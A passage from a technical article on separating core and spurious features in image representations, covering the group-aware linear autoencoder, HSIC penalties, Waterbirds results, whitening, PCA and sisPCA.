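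The gain depends heavily on the settings. Changing $\lambda_n$ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the accuracy under attack from 57.1% to 40.5%, which is below the accuracy with weight decay. Raising it to 1.0 emptied the label block and left the classifier at 32.7% even on clean images. Miklautz and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation images under a PGD attack on the whole image. This required no outlines, but it tuned the methods for the kind of robustness that they later measured.

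Two further tests measure reliance on natural backgrounds more directly than robustness to attack does, although each rests on a single training run. On ImageNet-9 images whose objects had been moved to the background of a random class, H-SPLID scored 59.5%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training. Its score fell 17.2 points from the original images, while that of ordinary training fell 22.8. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. H-SPLID scored about two points higher than ordinary training in both settings, so the gap between the two settings barely changed, from 19.9 points to 19.7. On this test, H-SPLID therefore relied on the surroundings about as much as ordinary training did.

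### What class labels cannot settle

The right-hand digit and the rotation angle are irrelevant to the label. A spurious feature is harder to remove because it predicts the label in the training data. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that H-SPLID cannot separate a feature from its context if the two always occur together, and that separating them would require outside knowledge. The difficulty can also arise when the association is imperfect.

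*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a binary label and two binary features, which can be thought of as the shape and colour of a digit. In the training data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different processes could produce this data. In one, shape is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time throughout, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the other process, colour is the core feature and agrees 85% of the time throughout, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are mixed, both processes produce exactly the same distribution of shape, colour and label, so no method given only this mixture can tell which process produced it, however much data it has. *ZIN* also proves more generally that any such distribution is compatible with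 a different choice of core features.

In this example, the DSF objective selects the same split whichever process generated the data, so it is right for only one of the processes. Colour carries 0.39 bits of information about the label and shape carries 0.19. Every other term in $J$ is the same for both splits, so $J$ is higher with colour in the label block and shape in the residual than with the reverse. That split is wrong if colour is the spurious feature.

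Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment. They compared EIIL, which tries to infer from the data which half each image belongs to, with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is given this information. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. When shape was the core feature, EIIL scored 67.2% and IRM scored 66.4%. When colour was the core feature, EIIL scored 17.8% and IRM scored 84.7%. EIIL succeeded in the first case because its built-in assumption happened to fit.

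More recent methods have the same problem. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) describes a network for skin images with one encoder for causal features and another for spurious ones. The network is trained to minimise an upper bound on the mutual information between the two sets of features, without labels for the spurious attribute. Mutual information is symmetric, so swapping what the two encoders represent would not change it. Something other than this penalty must therefore determine which encoder represents the lesion.

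Extra labels help only if the data contain the right variation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study data from several labelled environments, such as the two halves in the example above. They show for a linear model that the core features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data if the spurious features behave the same way in every environment. A few very different environments can help more than many similar ones.

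The group behind DSF had already made this distinction in *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), where their model removed nuisances without labels but used labels to remove biasing factors. Darbinyan and colleagues, who took the penalty for their linear autoencoder from DSF, also added background labels. Jaiswal and colleagues state in the DSF paper that methods without such annotations cannot remove biased information, because "there is no way to tell whether a predictive factor is biased or not".

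## The group-aware linear autoencoder and its loss

Darbinyan and colleagues add the missing background labels and train a linear autoencoder on a fixed representation. They call it group-aware because the class and background labels together determine an image's group. After training, the encoder takes only the representation as input, so new images don't need background labels.

### Why a linear map might be enough

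They first tried a simpler method, deleting individual numbers from the representation. They measured how strongly each number depends on pixels on the bird and on pixels elsewhere, and kept the numbers that depend mostly on the bird. This raised worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 and for RegNetY, another image network, but not for DINOv2, probably because single numbers in DINOv2 depend on both the bird and the rest of the image.

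Such a mixture can still be easy to undo. Let the bird $y$ and the background $c$ each be 1 or −1, and let the representation be

$$z = \left(y + \tfrac12 c,\;\; \tfrac12 y + c\right).$$

Deleting $z_1$ or $z_2$ leaves a number that depends on both bird and background. But $(4z_1 - 2z_2)/3$ equals $y$, and $(4z_2 - 2z_1)/3$ equals $c$. Darbinyan and colleagues observed that a linear layer predicts both the label and the background well from $z$. They therefore supposed that the network mixes the two linearly, as in this example, and that another linear map can reverse the mixing.

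The observation is weaker than the hypothesis. For example, a linear classifier can recover both the label and the background from the representation $(y, c, yc)$. But the third number, which shows whether the bird and background match, is not a sum of a bird part and a background part, so it doesn't belong in either block.

Other work gives the hypothesis some support. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a Waterbirds classifier's class scores for an image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. Linear mixing would produce this pattern, but the two class scores depend on at most two directions of a 2,048-dimensional representation, so they provide little evidence about the others.

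In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style with three kinds of linear map. For Swin-Base, an image network, they measured how often an image's nearest neighbours shared its style, and took the ratio of the style block's result to the content block's. The ratio was 1.1 when the map could only reorder the numbers in the representation, 7.2 when it could rotate the representation, and 16.1 when it could be any invertible matrix within a limit on stretching. ResNets were the main exception, with weak retrieval of style under all three maps. One of the three networks in Darbinyan and colleagues' experiments is a ResNet.

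### Encoder, classifiers and decoder

The encoder, the decoder and the two linear classifiers have the same form as in the generic objective. The label block takes up 128 of the 2,048 dimensions for ResNet-50, 462 of 7,392 for RegNetY and 96 of 768 for DINOv2.

The sizes of the three blocks add up to $d$, the number of entries in $z$. If the representation varies in all $d$ directions, exact reconstruction requires an invertible encoder, and every direction of every block must carry something that the others do not. A linear classifier needs only one direction to separate two classes, so in the ResNet-50 version the other 127 directions of the label block must hold further information about the image. The loss requires only that this information be independent of $z_c$, so the label block can contain much besides the label.

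After training the autoencoder, Darbinyan and colleagues fit a new linear classifier on $z_y$. If $E_y$ is the part of the encoder that computes the label block, the new classifier's score is

$$w^\top z_y + b = w^\top E_y z + b = (E_y^\top w)^\top z + b ,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the original representation. The autoencoder makes no new classifiers available. It restricts the choice to those whose weights have the form $E_y^\top w$, and this helps to the extent that the excluded ones rely on the background.

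### The four terms

Darbinyan and colleagues set the two weights of the generic objective to 10 and 50:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(W_y z_y, y) + \mathrm{CE}(W_c z_c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c).$$

Without the label loss, the encoder could put the bird in the residual and fill the label block $z_y$ with anything independent of the background, such as the brightness of the picture.

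Dropping the background loss would also harm the label block $z_y$. The HSIC penalty keeps information out of $z_y$ only if the background block $z_c$ contains it. Without the background loss, $z_c$ could hold the brightness instead of the water, and the penalty would then keep brightness out of $z_y$ but leave the water in.

The residual $z_n$ appears only in the reconstruction term. Without that term, training would never adjust the part of the encoder that computes $z_n$, and the residual would remain the random projection of $z$ it was at initialization.

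Without the HSIC term, some leakage would reduce the reconstruction loss, because the label block has 127 directions to fill and the decoder also has to reproduce the background.

Darbinyan and colleagues write the reconstruction error without a square, whereas autoencoders usually use the squared error. If the missing square is a typo, the weight of 10 balances reconstruction against the penalty differently. For example, an error of length 0.1 adds 1 to the loss as printed, but 0.1 with the square.

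### Why the groups have to be balanced

On the original training set even a perfect separation incurs the penalty, because label and background are correlated there. The group counts, which *Mind the GAP* (2024) also lists, add up to 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, and to 1,241 water backgrounds and 3,554 land backgrounds. For two variables with two values each, the correlation is the product of the matching counts minus the product of the mismatched counts, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

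$$\rho = \frac{1057 \cdot 3498 - 56 \cdot 184}{\sqrt{1113 \cdot 3682 \cdot 1241 \cdot 3554}} = \frac{3{,}687{,}082}{4{,}251{,}420} \approx 0.87 .$$

Suppose the encoder separated bird and background perfectly, with $z_y$ equal to 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and $z_c$ equal to 1 for water and −1 for land. On these images the covariance of the two blocks is 0.64. HSIC with linear kernels is the square of this covariance, 0.41, and multiplying by 50 gives a penalty of about 21. Predicting both labels perfectly, instead of always predicting their overall frequencies, lowers the sum of the two classification losses by only 1.1, so training on the original data would push the encoder away from perfect separation.

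Darbinyan and colleagues avoid this by balancing the groups. With 3,498 images in each group, the numerator is $3498^2 - 3498^2 = 0$, so the correlation is also zero. The two perfect blocks are then independent, so HSIC is zero with any kernel.

Balancing also changes the label loss. In the original data, the background alone predicts the label for 95% of the images, so background information that leaks into $z_y$ helps the label classifier. In the balanced data, the background alone predicts the label no better than chance, so this leak no longer lowers the label loss.

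Even with repetition, the group of waterbirds on land contains only 56 different images. Each direction of the ResNet-50 encoder has 2,048 adjustable weights, so the encoder could make the blocks look independent on those 56 images without making them independent on new ones.

### The unconstrained residual

Darbinyan and colleagues assume that $z_n$ will store information irrelevant to both labels, but nothing in the loss enforces this.

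An invertible encoder cannot put an exact duplicate of one direction in two blocks, but several directions in a representation may encode the same feature. Suppose two of the numbers in $z$ both indicate water, each with its own small error. The encoder can send one to $z_c$ and the other to $z_n$. The background classifier still works, the penalty does not cover the second number, and reconstruction requires both because their errors differ. The background can then be recovered almost perfectly from the residual, and the same can happen with the bird. Saha and colleagues also use maps with a residual block, and report that it is "not purely nuisance".

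Background information in the residual does not harm a classifier that uses only $z_y$, but the classifier loses any information about the bird that ends up there. The residual matters more when the goal is to delete the background and keep everything else, because the other two blocks may still contain information about the water after $z_c$ is removed.

### The unstated kernel

The published description omits the kernel, its width, and how the encoder divides the remaining numbers between $z_c$ and $z_n$. The penalty comes from DSF, where Jaiswal and colleagues assumed universal kernels, so a Gaussian kernel is a reasonable guess.

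The choice of kernel determines what kind of leakage the penalty can detect. Suppose the label block also contains the number $yc$ from the earlier example, so that $z_y = (y, yc)$ and $z_c = c$. On balanced data, neither number in the label block correlates with $c$, so HSIC with linear kernels is zero, but multiplying the two numbers gives $c$ exactly. With Gaussian kernels of width 1, HSIC is about 0.08, which adds 4 to the loss. The difference would matter most for a nonlinear classifier, because a linear one cannot fully recover the background from this block.

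The effect of the weight of 50 also depends on the kernel. If both blocks contain the same variable with values $s$ and $-s$, each equally often, HSIC with linear kernels is $s^4$. The weighted penalty is then 50 when $s = 1$ and 500,000 when $s = 10$. With Gaussian kernels, the weighted penalty for this example never exceeds 12.5. Anyone who rebuilds the method has to choose a kernel and then probably tune the weight again.

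### Shrinking a direction instead of removing it

The encoder can lower HSIC by shrinking a whole block, and also by shrinking only the part that leaks. Let the label block contain the bird and a leaked background signal scaled by a factor $s$, so that $z_y = (y, sc)$, and let $z_c = c$. On balanced data the bird has no covariance with the background, and the leaked signal has covariance $s$. With linear kernels, HSIC adds up the squared covariances:

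$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c) = \mathrm{cov}(y, c)^2 + \mathrm{cov}(sc, c)^2 = 0 + s^2 .$$

Scaling the leak by 0.01 therefore lowers the penalty 10,000-fold, from 50 to 0.005. The sign of the second number still shows the background of every image, and the decoder can undo the scaling by multiplying that number by 100, so no other term in the loss has to rise.

As with whole blocks, a Gaussian kernel of fixed width does not prevent this. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses a normalised form of HSIC called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which divides $\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c)$ by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_y)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_c, z_c)$. CKA does not prevent it either, because the normalisation cancels a change in the scale of a whole block, whereas here the bird keeps its size and only the leak shrinks.

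| Scale $s$ of the leak | HSIC, linear | HSIC, Gaussian of width 1 | CKA, linear | Factor that restores the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Removing the leak altogether would bring the penalty to zero and make the loss slightly lower. But the blocks have fixed sizes, so moving a direction out of $z_y$ means moving another one in. Shrinking the direction instead requires only smaller encoder weights and larger decoder weights. Darbinyan and colleagues expect this, writing that the encoder "needs to shrink some directions", for example those of the spurious features.

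The classifier that they fit afterwards can reverse this shrinking, because it has no penalty on large weights. They also appear to fit it on the original, unbalanced training set, where the background again helps to predict the label, so reversing the shrinking would improve the fit. If the two classes overlap in the label block, the best-fitting classifier makes the same predictions for every $s$ above zero. If a flat boundary separates the training images perfectly, no finite weights minimise the loss, and the result depends on the optimiser and on where it stops. The scale of the inputs can then influence the solution, and shrinking may give some protection.

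Darbinyan and colleagues remove the shrunken directions by applying PCA to $z_y$ and keeping only the components with the most variance. In the example, the bird has a variance of 1 and the leak a variance of 0.0001, so keeping one component deletes the leak, and no later weight can recover it. This works only if the core features have more variance in $z_y$ than the spurious ones, which the loss encourages but does not guarantee.

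Constraining the encoder can limit the shrinking during training. Su and colleagues, for example, fix the length of each direction. Saha and colleagues bound the condition number of their map, which is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches a vector. With a bound of 10, the map can shrink one direction at most tenfold relative to the others. If the others keep their scale, the linear penalty on a leak can fall by a factor of at most 100.

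Measures of dependence that ignore the scale of every direction fail on small samples. One such measure is canonical correlation, which would be 1 in the example for any $s$ above zero. Kornblith and colleagues prove that these measures return the same value whatever a block contains once it has at least as many independent directions as there are images. For a label block of 128 numbers, a training batch of 128 images would already be too small.

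## What the group-aware autoencoder achieved on Waterbirds

In 2023, Darbinyan and colleagues tested their method on three networks with fixed weights. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and RegNetY was trained first on photographs with hashtags and then on ImageNet. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information across them.

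They trained linear classifiers on each representation using L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients, with no penalty on large weights. To see how much the results depended on the particular training images, they drew five samples with replacement from the original training set, each the same size as the original, and averaged the five test results. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct images, so it typically included only about 35 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

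### Deleting neurons that depend on the background

When Darbinyan and colleagues deleted individual numbers from the representation, which they call neurons, they chose them by a score. To compute it, they outlined the bird in every training image with Detic, a segmentation model. They then used a method called Integrated Gradients to measure how strongly each pixel affects each neuron. It fades the image in from a blank one and adds up the neuron's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. If $a_i(p)$ is the result for neuron $i$ and pixel $p$, and $B$ is the set of bird pixels, the neuron's score on one image is

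$$s_i = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} |a_i(p)| \;-\; \frac{1}{|B^c|}\sum_{p \notin B} |a_i(p)| ,$$

where $B^c$ is the set of all other pixels. Using averages keeps the larger area of the background from dominating the score. The final score is the mean over the training set. They call it "spuriousness", although a high value means that the neuron depends mostly on the bird.

They kept the $N$ neurons with the highest scores and trained a classifier on those alone. With 100 of the 2,048 neurons of ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.7%. The gain appeared with as few as 50 neurons and lasted up to 260. For RegNetY, it lasted up to at least 1,000 of the 7,392 neurons. On DINOv2, where deletion made the classifier worse, the scores varied less from neuron to neuron.

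A classifier with fewer inputs has less room to memorise the training images, which alone might explain the gain. To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, they rotated the representation by a random matrix before scoring. A rotation preserves all distances but turns every neuron into a mixture of all the old ones. With the 300 best rotated neurons, ResNet-50 reached only 55.8%. For equal $N$, the rotated neurons did clearly worse than the original ones up to about 250 neurons for ResNet-50 and 150 for RegNetY. In these two networks, background information therefore lies partly along single neurons. The rotation made much less difference to DINOv2, whose single neurons were only weakly aligned with background information.

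Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, found a similar contrast using a different score, the share of a neuron's most active image region that falls on the spurious feature. One of their datasets contains photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, some neurons responded consistently to the patch, some responded consistently to the lesion, and others varied between the two from image to image. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy from 37% to 40% on malignant lesions with a patch. When they also retrained the last layer on balanced groups, disconnecting those neurons raised it from 51% to 56%. Neurons that encoded only the spurious feature were harder to find in vision transformers.

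Average pooling is one cause of the mixing that remains in convolutional networks. Just before the final representation, each neuron has a grid of values, one for each location in the image, and pooling replaces the grid with its average. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) examined this step on images that join a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) to a photograph of an object. They swapped one half at a time and measured how much each value changed. The values at many locations depended almost entirely on one half, but the averages depended on both.

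This pooling also gives some support to the idea that a linear map could separate bird from background. The average over all locations is the sum of a part from the bird's locations and a part from the rest, so the two are mixed linearly. The argument is only approximate, because by this stage each location also carries information from its surroundings.

In transformers, the background may be easier to isolate before the final representation. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes an experiment on several networks. For each, the researchers chose ten internal components associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their outputs with the averages over Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose in every network.

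### Accuracy of the label block

Darbinyan and colleagues judged the autoencoder against an estimate of how well a linear classifier would do if bird and background were uncorrelated. They split the balanced Waterbirds test set into five parts, trained the classifier on four, and measured its worst-group accuracy on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. They call the average an upper bound.

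It is better to treat the "bound" as a reference value than as a strict limit. Le and colleagues count 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set, so one part contains little more than 100 waterbirds on land. Sampling error alone would then give a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for ResNet-50, close to the 3.9 points reported. Taking the worst of several noisy group accuracies also lowers the estimate. In overall accuracy, one version of the method exceeds the "bound", with 93.9% against 92.3%.

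| Worst-group accuracy | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on $z$ | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Label block $z_y$ | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 principal components of $z_y$ | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Reference value ("upper bound") | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

The label block closed about four fifths of the gap between standard training and the reference value for ResNet-50 and DINOv2, but little more than a third for RegNetY. With 20 principal components, ResNet-50 and DINOv2 came within about a point of the reference value, while RegNetY remained 3.7 points below. For DINOv2, using 20 components instead of the whole label block raised the result by only half a point, or about three of 642 waterbirds.

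DINOv2 provides the best evidence for using a linear map. Deleting its neurons had not helped, but linearly recombining them gained five points. This is somewhat surprising, because Zaazou and Thomas found that DINOv2 was among the networks whose representation of a scene least resembled the sum of its object and background representations. A low score on that test evidently does not rule out a useful linear split. For RegNetY, the label block did no better than many of the classifiers trained on selected neurons. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that this representation was already disentangled, but the gap to the reference value suggests that this was only partly true.

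They also applied the neuron score to the autoencoder's output. On ResNet-50, the 20 best numbers in the label block gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.0%, almost the same as the 20 principal components. Choosing the 20 best from all three blocks of the code gave the same accuracy, probably because the selection picked the same 20 numbers both times. That would mean the numbers most dependent on the bird were all in the label block. This further selection did not help on the other two networks.

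The autoencoder used background labels and balanced groups, while standard training used neither. The comparison therefore does not show whether a simpler use of the same labels, such as retraining the linear classifier on balanced data, would work as well.

### Why the full code beat the original representation

On ResNet-50, a classifier trained on all three blocks of the code had worst-group accuracy 6 points higher than one trained on $z$. In principle, it should do no better, because the encoder $E$ is linear and makes no new classifiers available.

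Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the encoder lost some information, which happened to include spurious features. This is possible, but the encoder is a square matrix, which loses information only if it maps some direction to zero, and training rarely produces an exact zero. Imperfect reconstruction would not prove a loss either, because the error could come from the decoder.

Another explanation is that the optimiser reached a different classifier because the encoder had changed the scale of some directions. Weights $v$ on the code $Ez$ act on $z$ as $w = E^\top v$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the code changes $v$ by $-\eta E g$, and hence changes $w$ by

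$$-\eta\, E^\top E\, g .$$

A step taken directly on $z$ would change $w$ by $-\eta g$. The two steps are the same if $E$ is a rotation, because $E^\top E$ is then the identity. If $E$ shrinks a direction tenfold, progress along that direction is a hundred times slower.

This matters mainly when a flat boundary separates the training images perfectly, so that the two routes have no common minimum to reach. ResNet-50's representation almost certainly allowed such a boundary. Points with random labels are nearly always separable if they number less than about twice the weights. Each resampled training set had about 3,030 different images, and the classifier had 2,049 weights including the constant. Real labels, which the representation predicts well, are easier to separate than random ones.

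Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse which classifier training selects in this situation. With plain gradient descent, or with a penalty on the squared weights that shrinks towards zero, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin classifier. This is the solution of

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top z_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training image } i .$$

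To see the role of scale, rewrite the weights in coordinates where every direction of the data has variance 1. If $\lambda_k$ is the original variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the classifier's weight in the new coordinates, then

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} .$$

Using a high-variance direction adds little to this sum, so the max-margin classifier tends to use such directions even if they belong to the background.

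A small example shows how this preference can reverse a prediction. Take one training image from each group, with bird $y$ and background $c$ equal to 1 or −1. Let $m$ be a chance detail that identifies the two minority images: 1 for the waterbird on land, −1 for the landbird on water and 0 for the other two. Suppose the representation is $z = (y,\, 2c,\, 4m)$. The max-margin classifier then has the weights $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, so its score is

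$$\frac{y + 2c + 4m}{3} .$$

The classifier labels all four images correctly by relying mostly on the background and memorising the two exceptions. A new waterbird on land lacks the chance detail, so its score is $(1-2)/3 = -\tfrac13$, and the classifier labels it a landbird.

If an invertible matrix now shrinks the second number tenfold, the max-margin score becomes approximately $0.96\,y + 0.04\,c + 0.08\,m$. The new waterbird on land scores 0.92, so it is classified correctly. The background is still perfectly readable from the representation, but using it now requires large weights.

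Holstege and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind on real images. They trained linear classifiers on a ResNet-50 representation of Waterbirds before and after whitening. Whitening removes correlations between the numbers in the representation and gives every direction the same variance, without using class or background labels. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Scaling each number to variance 1 without removing the correlations gave a worst-group accuracy 23.6 points lower than whitening did. The choice of scale alone can evidently produce a difference larger than 6 points.

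However, the setting was slightly different, because Holstege and colleagues had already trained their network on Waterbirds and penalized large weights in their classifiers. The result about max-margin classifiers also may not hold exactly for L-BFGS, which takes a different path from gradient descent and stops after a finite number of steps. Scale does not explain why only ResNet-50 improved, either. RegNetY's representation has more dimensions than there are training images, so its data were almost certainly separable too.

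The two explanations overlap, because the optimiser may stop before it uses a direction that the encoder has shrunk almost to zero. Whitening could help distinguish them. If $E$ is invertible, whitening $z$ and whitening $Ez$ give the same data up to a rotation, and a rotation does not affect the classifier. The 6-point advantage should then disappear. If it persisted, the encoder would probably have lost information.

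### Why PCA helps only after the split

On the original ResNet-50 representation, keeping only the 20 principal components with the most variance lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 51.3%. On the label block, the same operation raised it from 78.7% to 81.7%. Keeping all the principal components of the label block, which only rotates it, left accuracy at 78.7%, so the gain came from removing the lower-variance components.

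The opposite effects make sense if the autoencoder changed which features vary most. The leading components of $z$ usually contain spurious features, according to Darbinyan and colleagues, so keeping only these components discards much of the information about the bird. In the label block, the independence penalty favours shrinking the background, so PCA should mostly delete background directions and keep the bird. Deleting the small components could help in this way only if the encoder had left some of the background in.

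PCA might also have helped by limiting memorisation, since a classifier with 20 inputs cannot use thousands of small details to fit the exceptions in the training set. The result on $z$ shows that a smaller input alone is not enough, but in the label block both effects may have contributed. Training a classifier to predict the background from the discarded components would show how much background information they contained. Darbinyan and colleagues did not report such a test.

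The scores with 20 components suggest that those components retained little usable background information. A classifier with so few inputs probably cannot separate all the training images, and if it can't, shrinking a direction would not keep it from relying on that direction. If the background had remained clearly readable, the classifier would have given it substantial weight, because background and label agree 95% of the time in the original training data.

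Whitening enlarges low-variance directions, while PCA deletes them. Both can help because they start from different representations. In the original representation, much of the background lies along high-variance directions, and whitening removes their advantage in scale. In the label block, whitening would enlarge the background directions that the encoder had shrunk, so it would probably lower worst-group accuracy.

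### Limits and later extensions

All these results come from one dataset with one binary spurious attribute. The pasted birds also have no physical effect on their backgrounds, whereas in an ordinary photograph the water may reflect the bird or hide its legs. Darbinyan and colleagues planned experiments on more datasets, but no replication of the autoencoder elsewhere seems to have appeared.

The results also depend on the optimiser. Darbinyan and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small batches of images, can produce very different classifiers, some with higher worst-group accuracy, especially when training stops early. The baseline of 60.2% therefore reflects one way of training a linear classifier on this representation, and another might reduce the autoencoder's advantage. Darbinyan and colleagues also do not explain how they chose 20 components.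 If they used test accuracy to choose, the PCA figures are somewhat optimistic.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder for a similar purpose in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. This type of autoencoder maps the representation to a larger set of units, and a penalty keeps most of them near zero for any given image. The researchers trained it without a label block or an independence penalty. They then set the 1% of units that correlated most strongly with the background to zero and passed the reconstructed representation to the original classifier. Because they did not retrain this classifier, it could not reverse the removal by giving the background larger weights.

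With a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the group-aware autoencoder raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3% using only 25 labelled images per group. Using 200 per group made little difference, giving 83.6%. With labelled examples of waterbirds only, on both backgrounds, accuracy was between 81.8% and 83.9%. Each test group had 100 images, too few to distinguish the autoencoder's results from one another reliably.

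The gain was less impressive for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. With 200 labelled images per group, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.2% to 50.3%, but training on a balanced subset reached 72.1%. As with the linear autoencoder, the benefit depended strongly on the network that produced the representation.

Zaazou and Thomas changed the network itself, which let them handle training data with no minority images. They pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting representations. Averaging preserves the bird, which the images share, and cancels much of the variation in background. They then trained the network to produce this average for the bird on any background. A linear classifier on the new representation exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy even though every waterbird in its training set was on water and every landbird on land. The group-aware autoencoder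 would fail on such data, but Zaazou and Thomas had already supplied the missing combinations of bird and background, using bird outlines and artificial images.

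## Supervised independent subspace PCA

What the group-aware autoencoder learns depends on the optimiser and on an unstated kernel. Supervised independent subspace PCA (sisPCA) (Su et al., 2024) also splits a representation linearly into blocks with an HSIC penalty between them, but with linear kernels it can compute each block exactly while the others stay fixed. It was developed for biological measurements, though the input can be any table of numbers.

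### The objective

Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ samples and one column for each of $p$ features, centred so that every column has mean zero. A $p \times d$ matrix $U_y$ computes the label block $Z_y = X U_y$, whose rows are the vectors $z_y$ of the individual samples. $U_c$ does the same for a second attribute. With two targets, sisPCA maximises

$$\mathrm{tr}(K_{Z_y} H K_y H) + \mathrm{tr}(K_{Z_c} H K_c H) - \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(K_{Z_y} H K_{Z_c} H),$$

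subject to $U_y^\top U_y = I$ and $U_c^\top U_c = I$. The matrix $K_y$ holds the similarities between the samples' labels, and $K_{Z_y}$ holds the similarities between their label blocks. Each trace is an HSIC without its constant factor. The first two terms reward each block for depending on its own target, so HSIC also does the work that cross-entropy does in the group-aware autoencoder. The third term penalises dependence between the blocks. Further targets add one reward each and one penalty for each pair of blocks.

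For a categorical target, the similarity of two samples is 1 if they belong to the same category and 0 otherwise. For a continuous target, it is the product of the two values. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives supervised PCA, an older method without a penalty.

The columns of $U_y$ have a fixed length, but the scale of the data still affects the balance between the rewards and the penalty. With linear kernels on the blocks, multiplying all features by 10 multiplies the rewards by 100 and the penalty by 10,000, so a value of $\lambda$ that works well for one dataset may work badly for another.

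The linear kernel on the label block is $K_{Z_y} = Z_y Z_y^\top$. Since $X$ is centred, the matrices $H$ change nothing, and the trace in the penalty becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}(Z_y Z_y^\top Z_c Z_c^\top) = \mathrm{tr}\big((Z_y^\top Z_c)^\top (Z_y^\top Z_c)\big) = \lVert Z_y^\top Z_c \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the last expression is the sum of the squared entries of $Z_y^\top Z_c$. Each entry is $n-1$ times the covariance between one number in the label block and one in the other block. The penalty is zero exactly when all these covariances are zero. This does not require the directions in $U_y$ to be perpendicular to those in $U_c$.

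### The equivalence with a linear autoencoder

Su and colleagues prove that this objective amounts to the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder plus a penalty. The proof starts from ordinary PCA. If the encoder is $U$ and the decoder is its transpose, then $U^\top U = I$ gives

$$\lVert X - X U U^\top \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 - \lVert X U \rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $U$, so keeping as much variance as possible is the same as reconstructing as well as possible. To include a target, write its centred kernel as $K_y = L_y^\top L_y$. The reward for the label block is then $\lVert L_y X U_y \rVert_F^2$, and the same calculation applies to the table $L_y X$. Maximising the sisPCA objective therefore means minimising

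$$\lVert L_y (X - X U_y U_y^\top) \rVert_F^2 + \lVert L_c (X - X U_c U_c^\top) \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert Z_y^\top Z_c \rVert_F^2 .$$

The matrix $L_y$ determines what the label block has to reconstruct. For a categorical target, $L_y$ can have one row per category that sums that category's samples, so $L_y X$ contains each category's mean multiplied by its size. The block only has to reproduce these means, not the variation within each category. With two categories and centred data, it needs only one direction, the line through the two means.

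This task is narrower than that of the group-aware autoencoder, where the blocks jointly reconstruct every representation. In sisPCA, each block has its own decoder and its own reconstruction error. The model can lose information that is irrelevant to all the targets without penalty.

### Solving for one block at a time

With the second block fixed, the part of the objective that involves $U_y$ is

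$$\mathrm{tr}\big(U_y^\top M U_y\big), \qquad M = X^\top \big(K_y - \lambda Z_c Z_c^\top\big) X .$$

$M$ is a symmetric $p \times p$ matrix. Directions that vary with the label have large values in it, and correlation with the other block reduces these values. The best $U_y$ with $d$ orthonormal columns consists of the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. The algorithm starts from random projections, computes this solution for the first block, uses the result to update the second, and repeats until the blocks stop changing. According to the documentation of sispca, the software package for the method, the eigendecomposition takes the most computation. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features.

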